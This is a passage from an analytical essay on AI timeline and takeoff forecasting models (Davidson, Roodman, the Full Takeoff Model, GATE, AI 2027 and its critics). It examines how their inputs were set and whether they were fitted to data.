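Davidson also updated the weights on different first-trial probabilities. He started with equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, and the failures moved them only to 39% and 61%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1. If 1/10 is added as a third candidate with equal weight, its weight drops from a third to 7%. The fact that AGI has not arrived is therefore good evidence against the early optimists, but it gives little help in choosing among the other views. Davidson therefore argued that a forecast below about 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before any research began,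 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Even the number of failures involves judgment. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there have been about 7,000 trials and the forecast falls to 0.2%. Davidson answered that technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technical progress gives 139 to 220 trials before 1956 and a central forecast of about 3%. The value of a matters less. Lowering it to 0.5, which makes each failure count double, reduces the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

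If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2025, the yearly chance falls only from 1/364 to 1/369. The forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because eleven years remain instead of sixteen. Davidson's overall forecast would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The five years to the end of 2025 included the advances in language models that helped to change Cotra's forecast, but Davidson had deliberately left out such evidence to give people a starting point they could adjust for what they knew about AI itself.

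Three academics reviewed the work. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, began by observing that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while other papers scatter them and readers have to search for them. The published version of the work lists its main inputs near the start, where they belong, because they largely determine the forecast.

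Another reviewer objected to expressing the uncertainty as one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin nobody knows anything about both get 50%, although a sensible person might bet on them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted distributions and choose actions that limit regret. This objection is about how to act on a forecast, and Davidson replied that answering it would require a model of the available actions and their payoffs. The same reviewer also doubted that the chance of success stays constant. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the modeler has to recalculate the inputs after each one. This second criticism concerns the likelihood, because a breakthrough can update a model only if the model represents breakthroughs.

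### Roodman's growth equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took a quantity with a long record, gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Its growth has sped up enormously over the long run. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. A simple equation for such a process makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

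growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before and Y reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

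Roodman added a constant rate of gain or loss, δ, and a random term:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over an instant dt, dW is a tiny step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Shocks such as a plague or an early invention change the level of GWP, which then affects all later growth. The odd exponent on the random term is there for convenience, because it makes Y^(−B) follow a process that economists already use in finance and whose probability distribution at any later time has an exact formula.

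That formula makes it possible to fit the equation. For any values of the four parameters, it gives the probability density of each observed GWP figure, given the figure before it. Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of the whole record:

L(s, B, δ, σ) = Π P(Y_i | Y_(i−1), s, B, δ, σ)

A computer then searches for the four parameter values that maximize L, a method called maximum likelihood. Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones because historians are much less sure of them. There is no prior, so the result is not a posterior. But the record constrains all four parameters together, and the projections draw them jointly from a distribution that reflects the precision of the estimates.

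The preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. The fit gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. Starting from GWP in 2019, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either way.

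Output cannot be infinite, as Roodman accepted, so the date is best read as a time by which growth would have become extraordinarily fast or the equation would have failed. The date depends only moderately on the uncertain ancient figures. Adjusting the figures up or down by their uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest ones, moves the median to 2043 or 2050. Using a series that goes back a million years, with annual figures after 1950, moves it to 2060.

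### Tests on later data

Simulations of the fitted equation from 10,000 BCE closely resemble history, and actual GWP mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weak test because the equation was fitted to the same history. For a stricter test, Roodman refitted the equation to the data before each observation, simulated thousands of paths forward, and checked where the real figure fell among them.

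When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Roodman reports that the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits by then included some of the industrial revolution. Observations since 1960 were low compared with the simulations. If the equation were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. A run of high results followed by a run of low ones means that growth changed in ways the equation cannot represent.

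The recent run of low results matters most for the projected date. Leaving out the shocks and δ, the time until infinite output is

T = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

An explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, therefore implies that the world economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year, but it had actually grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. With that rate and the same B, the formula gives a wait of about 50 years and a date near 2069. The median of 2047 thus assumes that the economy will return to a curve it has been falling behind for decades.

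Still, these errors are visible only because Roodman's equation has a likelihood. It has one even though nobody has seen an economic explosion, because it also predicts GWP at every date before the explosion, so each historical figure can count for or against it.

### Why the fit says little about AI

The equation has no terms for AI, computation, algorithms or researchers, so even a perfect estimate of B would not show how much effective compute AGI requires. Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of a future explosion, but he bases this on general reasoning about what machines might do, not on the fit. In a related simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse.

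The closest link to takeoff models is the return to research. Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman converts B into a measure of how each technical advance affects the productivity of further investment in technology. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means each advance makes the next one harder. The long record gives 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, which is roughly no effect. American data for 1930 to 2015 give about −3. Takeoff models need a number like this for AI research, and a modeler has no good way to decide from the history of the whole economy which figure is closer to the value for AI research.

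### Evidence from partial progress

Davidson acknowledged that counting failures is the wrong method when people can measure how much of a project is complete and how fast it is progressing. For example, to forecast when a chip will hold a certain number of transistors, one extrapolates the trend in transistor counts, and knowing that no chip has reached the target yet adds almost nothing.

Some versions of Davidson's model broke AGI into several steps that researchers had to complete in order. After about fifty years, their yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of about two of the simple model's. The steps made so little difference because the only observation was still that AGI had not arrived, which is true however many steps remain.

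Observing the steps would add information because the absence of AGI alone can be weak evidence about the rate of progress. Suppose that AGI takes ten steps, that researchers complete at most one a year, and that their yearly chance of completing the next one is either 1/10 or 1/30. The probability that they complete fewer than ten steps in 64 years is about 0.90 at the faster rate and almost 1 at the slower rate. The absence of AGI after 64 years therefore favours the slower rate by only 1.1 to 1.

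Now suppose people can also see that exactly six steps are complete. If q is the yearly chance of completing a step, the likelihood of this is proportional to q^6 × (1 − q)^58, which is about 12 times higher for q = 1/10 than for q = 1/30. The same 64 years are now strong evidence for the faster rate. A modeler who recorded only that AGI had not arrived would have updated slightly in the wrong direction.

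So it is not generally true that a milestone that hasn't happened yet has no likelihood, though it is nearly true for a model that predicts only a date. The only evidence available to update such a model is that the milestone hasn't arrived, which mostly rules out very early forecasts. A modeler can get more evidence by building a model that also predicts something measurable along the way, as later modelers could do with time horizons. This was hard in 2020 and 2021 because there was no agreed list of steps to AGI and little else to measure, as Cotra's rough comparisons of AI models with bees and mice show.

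Seeing six steps completed would still not help us tell whether AGI takes ten steps or twenty, just as measuring growth did not help us estimate the distance in the earlier worked example.

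## 2023 to early 2025: compute-centric takeoff models

Each run of Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model predicts the price of computation, the efficiency of AI algorithms, spending on training and the size of the world economy for every year. It also predicts the date of a milestone. People were already measuring the four yearly quantities in 2023, and had measured some of those quantities for decades. Modelers could therefore have used these measurements to define many likelihoods, which makes the model a good test of whether habit, more than missing data, kept them from conditioning on data.

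### From computation to automated work

Davidson took the model's distribution for the computation AGI requires from the biological anchors report and added one order of magnitude, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks is a higher bar than transformative AI. In the best-guess scenario, AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms to do all cognitive tasks and 10³² FLOP to do 20% of them. Davidson calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the "effective FLOP gap". As developers cross it, AI becomes able to do more tasks.

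The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

E = S × H × D

S is software, the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. H is hardware, measured in FLOP per dollar, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. Growth rates of a product add up, so

g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

These are continuous growth rates. A rate of 22% means multiplying by e^0.22, or about 1.25, each year.

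The next step is to work out what partial automation is worth. Davidson adapted a standard model from the economics of automation, in which output depends on many tasks that can only partly stand in for one another. Without machinery and other capital, it comes to

Y = [x × (C/x)^ρ + (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output and x is the share of tasks that AI has automated. C is AI labour, spread evenly over those tasks, and L is human labour, spread over the rest. The parameter ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If ρ is negative, the tasks that get too little work limit total output.

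Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and people concentrate on the other half. If AI matches their output per task, total output doubles. If AI produces ten times as much per task as people do, output rises 4.6-fold, using Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ. With the same ρ, unlimited AI labour raises output only eightfold, because people still have to do the remaining half. The formula for this limit is 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ), where x is the share of tasks automated.

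The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three functions of this general type as the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The first two also include capital, while the third uses computation for experiments instead. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

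### What research buys

Research turns into better software according to

S ∝ R^r, so that g(S) = r × g(R)

R is all the research done so far. Each doubling of R produces r doublings of S, where r is the return to research. Because R is a running total, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, which is how the equation represents ideas getting harder to find. Hardware follows the same equation with its own r.

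Davidson could estimate r for hardware from half a century of data. The longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the detailed reasoning behind the inputs, calculates r by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending on semiconductors.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending | Return to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
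| 2008 to 2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Whole period, 1970 to 2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| Graphics chips only, 2006 to 2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson used 5.2. The estimates have no standard errors, but the differences between periods give some idea of the uncertainty. They also suggest that returns have fallen, and r can decline further in the model as chips approach physical limits.

The software estimate is much shakier. Davidson took output growth from the same study of image classifiers that Cotra used, which implies 52% a year. He took input growth from a dissertation in which Tamay Besiroglu estimated research effort from the number of people publishing papers, adjusted for scientists' pay in each country. Effort grew by about 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Dividing 52 by 20 gives roughly 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25 because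 Cotra had assumed that progress towards AGI was about half as fast as progress on images.

Some of the evidence Davidson mentions supported a higher r. He thought research effort had probably grown more slowly than the author counts implied, which would make r higher than 2.5. People he spoke to also suggested that language models had recently improved faster than image classifiers. The *Takeoff speeds report* repeats Cotra's reasons for the cut, but mostly explains the size of the cut as a way to stay consistent with her. Using 2.5 would have brought AGI forward by about three years. In the Monte Carlo simulations, r for software ranged from 0.8 to 5.

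Another parameter, λ, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If doubling the staff less than doubles the work done in a year, the effective input can be modeled as the number of researchers raised to a power λ below 1. The historical growth rates then determine only the product r × λ, so high returns with severe crowding fit the data as well as lower returns with no crowding. The difference still matters for the forecast, since more crowding means a longer lag before a rise in spending speeds up progress.

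### The feedback loop

Better software increases effective compute, which lets developers train AI that can automate more tasks and lets them run more copies of it. The copies do more research, which improves software again. AI also speeds up hardware research, and a growing economy can pay for larger training runs.

Software research could in principle feed itself without any new chips. Suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of hardware. The amount of research done each year is then proportional to S, which is itself proportional to R^r, so

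g(R) ∝ R^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates and each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings get slower. The length of each software doubling relative to the previous one is 2^((1 − r)/r), as long as r stays constant. That is 0.87 for Davidson's central value of 1.25 and 0.66 for the unhalved 2.5, but 1.19 for the lowest value in the range, 0.8. The range therefore includes both an explosion and a fizzle, and the data on which it rests are counts of authors and a handful of image classifiers. (With crowded research, the condition for an explosion is that r × λ exceeds 1, so here the data do constrain the combination that matters.)

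The time to the first doubling depends on a longer chain of guesses. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 20,000 good AI software researchers, based on DeepMind's 1,000 employees and a guess that the whole field was twenty times larger. If they double software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson raised this to 4 million for the time when AGI arrives, because the easy ideas would be gone by then. If AGI were trained with 10³² FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run about 100 million copies of it on software research. They would do 4 million years of work in two weeks, though Davidson says about a month.

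### Inputs set by judgment

Much of the takeoff speed in the model comes from investment. Davidson assumed that once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, governments and companies would "wake up" to its value and spend on it as fast as they could. Nobody had observed the growth rates that would follow. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its numbers on investment and research returns "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

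| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for AGI, 2020 algorithms | 10³⁶ FLOP | Biological anchors distribution, raised tenfold | Judgment |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | 1 to 8 | Judgment |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | None given here | Judgment |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 across periods | Plug-in estimate |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | 0.8 to 5 | Plug-in estimate, halved by judgment |
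| Growth of world spending on chips after wake-up | 22% a year | 10% to 40% | Judgment |
| Growth of hardware research spending after wake-up | 17% a year | 8% to 35% | Judgment |
| Growth of software research spending after wake-up | 25% a year | 15% to 40% | Judgment |
| Automation at which wake-up occurs | 6% of tasks | None given here | Judgment |

Davidson's 22% for chip spending, for example, draws on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC (which suggested 15–30%), the growth of munitions production in the Second World War (20–30%) and the time it takes to build a chip factory (10–25%). It is roughly the average of the midpoints of these ranges. The method is sensible, but it's hard to say what observation before wake-up could test the result.

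The evidence on the effective FLOP gap is odder. Some studies suggest that a 10% larger human brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If AI models behave the same way, making a model ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to take it from an IQ of 45 to 155. A tenfold increase in size takes about a hundred times more training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson got a higher estimate by comparing GPT-3 with its predecessor, which had used about 300 times less effective compute. He roughly judged that AI would need two more such jumps to cross the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. He gave each type of evidence a weight from 1 to 5 and settled on four orders of magnitude, partly based on the weighted average.

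A reviewer objected to this procedure in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest useful tasks for AI, so the reviewer saw no clear reason why the range of human ability within one task, such as playing Go, should bear on it. Several other arguments give only lower bounds, and the reviewer thought Davidson should use the highest of these, but he appeared to average them. The reviewer thought the true gap might well be larger. These objections concern how Davidson built the prior, and he had no data to correct that prior with, because AI could do very little of the economy's work in 2023.

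### Running the model

Davidson's simplest calculation, in which people invest but AI automates nothing, gave a takeoff of eight years. A more careful simulation with further bottlenecks gave about twelve years. Adding automation shortened this to five, and the Monte Carlo median was three.

The Monte Carlo simulations drew each input on a logarithmic scale, and Davidson added correlations by hand. If one kind of AI spending grew quickly in a draw, the others usually did too, and a high requirement for AGI usually came with a wide gap. He suspected he had made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. But no draw could fall outside an input's range, which would make the extremes too mild.

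The computation required for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap, the crowding of research and the return to software research. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Davidson then applied judgment once more and "eye-ball adjusted" the distribution of takeoff speeds for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. The median stayed at about three years, but the fastest tenth of outcomes now took less than 0.3 years instead of 0.8, and the slowest tenth took more than 20 years instead of 12.5.

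### Reruns with newer data

The original settings put full automation in the early 2040s, or a few years sooner if developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. Reruns with newer figures for compute and algorithms give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, including John Crox's, described earlier, which gave 2030. The newer data moved the forecast by ten years or more, but only through replaced plug-in estimates, without any conditioning on the data.

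A modeler who replaces inputs one at a time can still attribute a surprise to the wrong input. Algorithms improved about 3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 110%, but the model used about 1.3-fold. In the model's equation, the continuous rate equals r × g(R), and many pairs of values for r and g(R) give the same rate. The last two columns below assume that AI does all software research on fixed hardware, that r stays constant, and that the first doubling of software takes one month.

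| Growth of cumulative research | r needed for 110% | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 5.5 | 0.57 | 2.3 months |
| 40% a year | 2.7 | 0.64 | 2.8 months |
| 88% a year | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |

All three pairs give the same progress today, so a rerun can match the new data with any of them. Their forecasts diverge once AI does the research, because r then determines how quickly progress compounds. Raising only r gives a more explosive takeoff than raising only the growth of research. Conditioning would keep all three pairs, weighted by their prior probabilities and any separate data on research effort, and carry the remaining uncertainty into the forecast.

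New growth data also affect the estimate of how much compute AGI requires. In five years, effective compute grows by 2.8 orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and by 5.1 at 10.7-fold a year. If developers have added that much compute without reaching AGI, many of the low requirements in the prior are wrong. Davidson left the requirement out of the redrawing step to avoid counting Cotra's own adjustment twice. That was correct in 2023, but the adjustment goes out of date as training runs grow. A rerun that updates only the growth rates keeps requirements that developers have since passed, so its median will be somewhat too early.

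A mistake in the equations is harder to fix by either method. Davidson's model multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. The reviewer pointed to experiments in which transformers, the design behind current language models, gained a larger advantage over an older type of network as the amount of computation grew. If that trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a single design change like this would be worth about 150 times more than the model allows. The model has no parameter for this effect, so conditioning it on fast algorithmic progress would raise the estimate of r or of the growth of research instead, and the posterior could be both narrow and wrong.

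### GATE

Investment in Davidson's model speeds up after wake-up, whether or not it pays off. Davidson called these assumptions "hacky". In March 2025, Epoch AI, which had written the code for the Full Takeoff Model, released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that treats investment more fully.

*GATE* (2025) keeps the main parts of its predecessor. Its requirement for full automation comes from the same kind of reasoning as biological anchors, research improves hardware and software with diminishing returns, and more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. It adds costs for expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly, since chip factories take time to build. Automation raises output, which pays for investment in further automation. Users can change how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, the returns to research, the costs of rapid expansion,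 the physical limits on hardware and the requirement for full automation.

With its median parameters, GATE puts AGI in 2034. It also shows how the economy could grow explosively while investing more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of. Epoch lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work, along with adjusting its equations and parameters "to produce realistic predictions of the AI trajectory".

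A lack of data is an unlikely explanation for this, since Epoch AI collects much of the data that other modelers use. In 2025 it published 38 short data analyses and four new tools for exploring data, covering subjects such as data centers and benchmarks. Some of GATE's parameters, such as the cost of expanding AI investment to a fifth of the economy, would still be hard to estimate, because no economy has invested close to that much in AI. But data on growth in computing capacity, spending and algorithmic efficiency could at least have ruled out some combinations of the other parameters.

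### How much is habit

The modelers seem to have known that they could update their inputs on data. Davidson's redrawing step already rejected draws that contradicted a fact about the present, and he used Bayesian reasoning when he took care not to count Cotra's adjustment twice. The same step could also have rejected draws that failed to reproduce the growth of software or hardware over the previous decade.

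The reviewer asked for something close to this. Under the heading "Lack of Validation", *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests running the model from 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years of AI progress. The reviewer acknowledged that Davidson had probably chosen some parameters with that decade in mind, but thought the check would be better than nothing. The reviewer also suggested identifying the model's earliest surprising predictions, for around 2027, so that people would know early whether to trust it. The reviewer rated the problem as medium severity and wasn't enthusiastic about any of these ideas.

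The public tools only calculate results from inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users enter parameters and see how the results change. The site also offers four ready-made analyses: the main Monte Carlo simulation, a more aggressive version, a ranking of the parameters by importance and a comparison of scenarios. Users can try any belief about the inputs, but the description mentions no way to enter an observation and get updated inputs back. One early user urged others to see how hard it was to make the model match their intuitions about takeoff. This is a good way to find contradictions in one's beliefs, but it fits the inputs to an expected answer rather than to data.

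Computing time may have been part of the reason. Epoch AI used the same announcement to ask for help from people experienced in optimising large Monte Carlo analyses. Rejecting draws that don't match the data lengthens the computation, because a strict test might keep only one draw in a hundred.

The clearest sign of habit is that modelers use new data, when they have it, for plug-in estimates. Epoch AI's review quotes two who have used its work this way. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says Epoch's reports have been a frequent source of parameter values for an updated timelines analysis. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says his team used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to estimate the recent rate of software progress, "which is input as a parameter" into their next model.

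This approach has a respectable precedent in economics, where macroeconomists have often calibrated their models by taking some parameters from earlier studies and setting others so that the model reproduces a few well-known facts. Takeoff modelers borrowed their equations from growth economics, so it's not surprising that they borrowed the method too. But this only partly explains their choice, because many macroeconomists now estimate their models with Bayesian methods, which takeoff modelers could have borrowed instead.

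A less charitable suspicion is that modelers adjust their inputs until the answer looks reasonable. Some readers of Cotra's report argue that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have changed another parameter and still ended up with a respectable date. They note that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. The reply is that she had very little choice about that parameter, since there was hardly any other study of algorithmic progress to use, and that most of her other inputs turned out about right. In Cotra's case the reply is more convincing than the suspicion, but it doesn't explain why Davidson kept her cautious adjustment three years later.

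Neither side can resolve the disagreement from the published numbers, because a forward model has no penalty for inputs that fit the data poorly, so its author can change any of them freely. With a likelihood, moving a parameter away from the data would visibly worsen the fit.

The best defense of these models is that they set out assumptions and show what follows from them. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says the model aims to illustrate "the key dynamics" of AI development and automation, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also says that its model is meant to illustrate. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* offers lessons for people who reject the framework. Some useful results don't require fitting the model to data. For a fixed AGI requirement, for example, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later, because weaker AI systems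 have less time to speed up research beforehand. Few people would guess this without a model, and the result doesn't depend on the exact value of r.

This defense works well for GATE, whose developers said that realistic predictions would take more work. It works less well for the Full Takeoff Model, because Davidson also published percentiles for the date of full automation and the speed of takeoff. A reader who sees a median of 2043 will reasonably treat it as a forecast. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought it valuable as a baseline that people could compare with reality over time.

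## 2025: the AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

In March 2025, METR published measurements that modelers could extrapolate to forecast when AI would automate programming. Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from one second to 16 hours, and gave the same tasks to AI systems released since 2019. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50% success, and its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading system in the series, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

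The longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it may have doubled every four months in 2024. In 2020 Cotra could compare AI only with bees and mice, but a modeler could now check a forecast against eleven measured points. If the trend did change in 2024, however, the older points might be misleading. The series is therefore a good test of whether breaks in trends are a reason not to fit models to data.

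### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses METR's series to model when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman coder". An AI company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast came out in April 2025 with "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

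The simpler of their two methods estimates how long AI will take to get from a 15-minute time horizon to the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Brackets in the table show 80% intervals, and a year means a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's figure |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Measured trends, weighed by judgment |
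| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Judgment |
| Chance that all doublings take equally long | 45% | 50% | Judgment |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% | Judgment |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from superhuman coders | 8.5-fold (2.5 to 40) | 5.5-fold (2 to 20) | Judgment |
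| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgment |

The model's doubling time is an estimate from data that Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted by judgment. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and a separate coding benchmark showed 2.5 months. They judged the long-term trend more robust but the recent trends faster, and settled on 4.5 months.

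The required horizon has a weaker basis. Lifland thought that real programming work at an AI company calls for a horizon of about six months, then raised this to ten years to allow for the difference between that work and METR's tasks. His requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's 1.5 months, but reaching it takes only about six more doublings. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes ten doublings to reach 1.5 months and a little over sixteen to reach ten years.

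Lifland and Jurkovic ran a forward Monte Carlo simulation in which progress sped up as AI took over more of the research. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and the 80% range was October 2025 to 2039.

### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. The time needed for n doublings is then

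t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n approaches zero and the total approaches T₀/α. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which with T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1 is 45 months. Solving for the horizon H at time t, with H₀ as the starting horizon, gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

For α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so H rises sharply as the bracket nears zero. The next table leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

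| Months from the start | Equal doublings of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first year, so it is hard to tell from early data which curve is right. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150.

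Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. The recent doubling time in METR's data was half the long-run one, though it came from few systems. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They guessed that the step from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as the step from an hour to a week. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess is consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

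The most interesting argument is that horizon growth must become superexponential at some point if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. A horizon refers to tasks that people can do, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon. I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it doesn't establish when the steepening starts or how strong it is, and the forecast depends on both.

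### Running the model backwards

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. titotal's main objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had hardly compared their curves with METR's past data. titotal made the comparison by running the model backwards from 2025.

We can do a rough version of the check with the formulas above. GPT-3, from mid-2020, had a horizon of about 2 seconds at 80% success, nearly nine doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 57 months after GPT-3. Equal doublings of 4.5 months would have covered the gap in 40 months, while doublings that shrink by 10% each would have taken 69. The curves aren't absurdly far off, but neither fits well.

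The full model did worse, because it also included the speed-up from AI-assisted research. Its code calculated the factor m by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress as

m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^p

Here m₀ is the factor in 2025, about 1.1, m₁ is the factor once superhuman coders arrive, and p is the share of the distance to them that AI has covered. Before 2025, p is negative and m falls below 1, which would mean that AI slowed research down. Running the model backward implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%. With the model's speed-up included, the median curve with shrinking doublings missed METR's past data entirely, and the curve with equal doublings fitted only loosely.

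Lifland traced the problem to a coding error. He had meant to apply the formula only to the part of m above 1:

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^p

With Lifland's median of 8.5 for m₁, the published code gave a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point, while the intended formula gives 1.87. The correction moved the median date nine months later. It also made the curve with shrinking doublings fit past data much better and the curve with equal doublings fit the earliest points worse. Lifland attributed the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication, and said that running it backwards would have exposed the error.

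That admission bears on why modelers don't fit their models to data, because METR's data were already public and one outsider did the check in their spare time. Lifland did have reasons not to rely too heavily on the data. The oldest points come from very short tasks unlike the later ones, and METR's series combines three sets of tasks. These reasons justify giving the old points less weight, as Roodman did with ancient economic output, but not ignoring them.

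### A starting point that barely matters

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

The result follows from the formula for shrinking doublings. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, but the horizon still becomes infinite at T₀/α, which does not depend on H₀. The wait for Lifland's ten-year requirement grows only from 37 months to just under 45. If every doubling took the same time, it would grow from about six years to more than nineteen.

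Lifland answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. A lower starting horizon should therefore come with a longer first doubling. On the model's curve, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is a good answer, and it also supports fitting the inputs jointly. The starting horizon, the doubling time and the shrinkage describe one curve, so evidence about any of them bears on the others.

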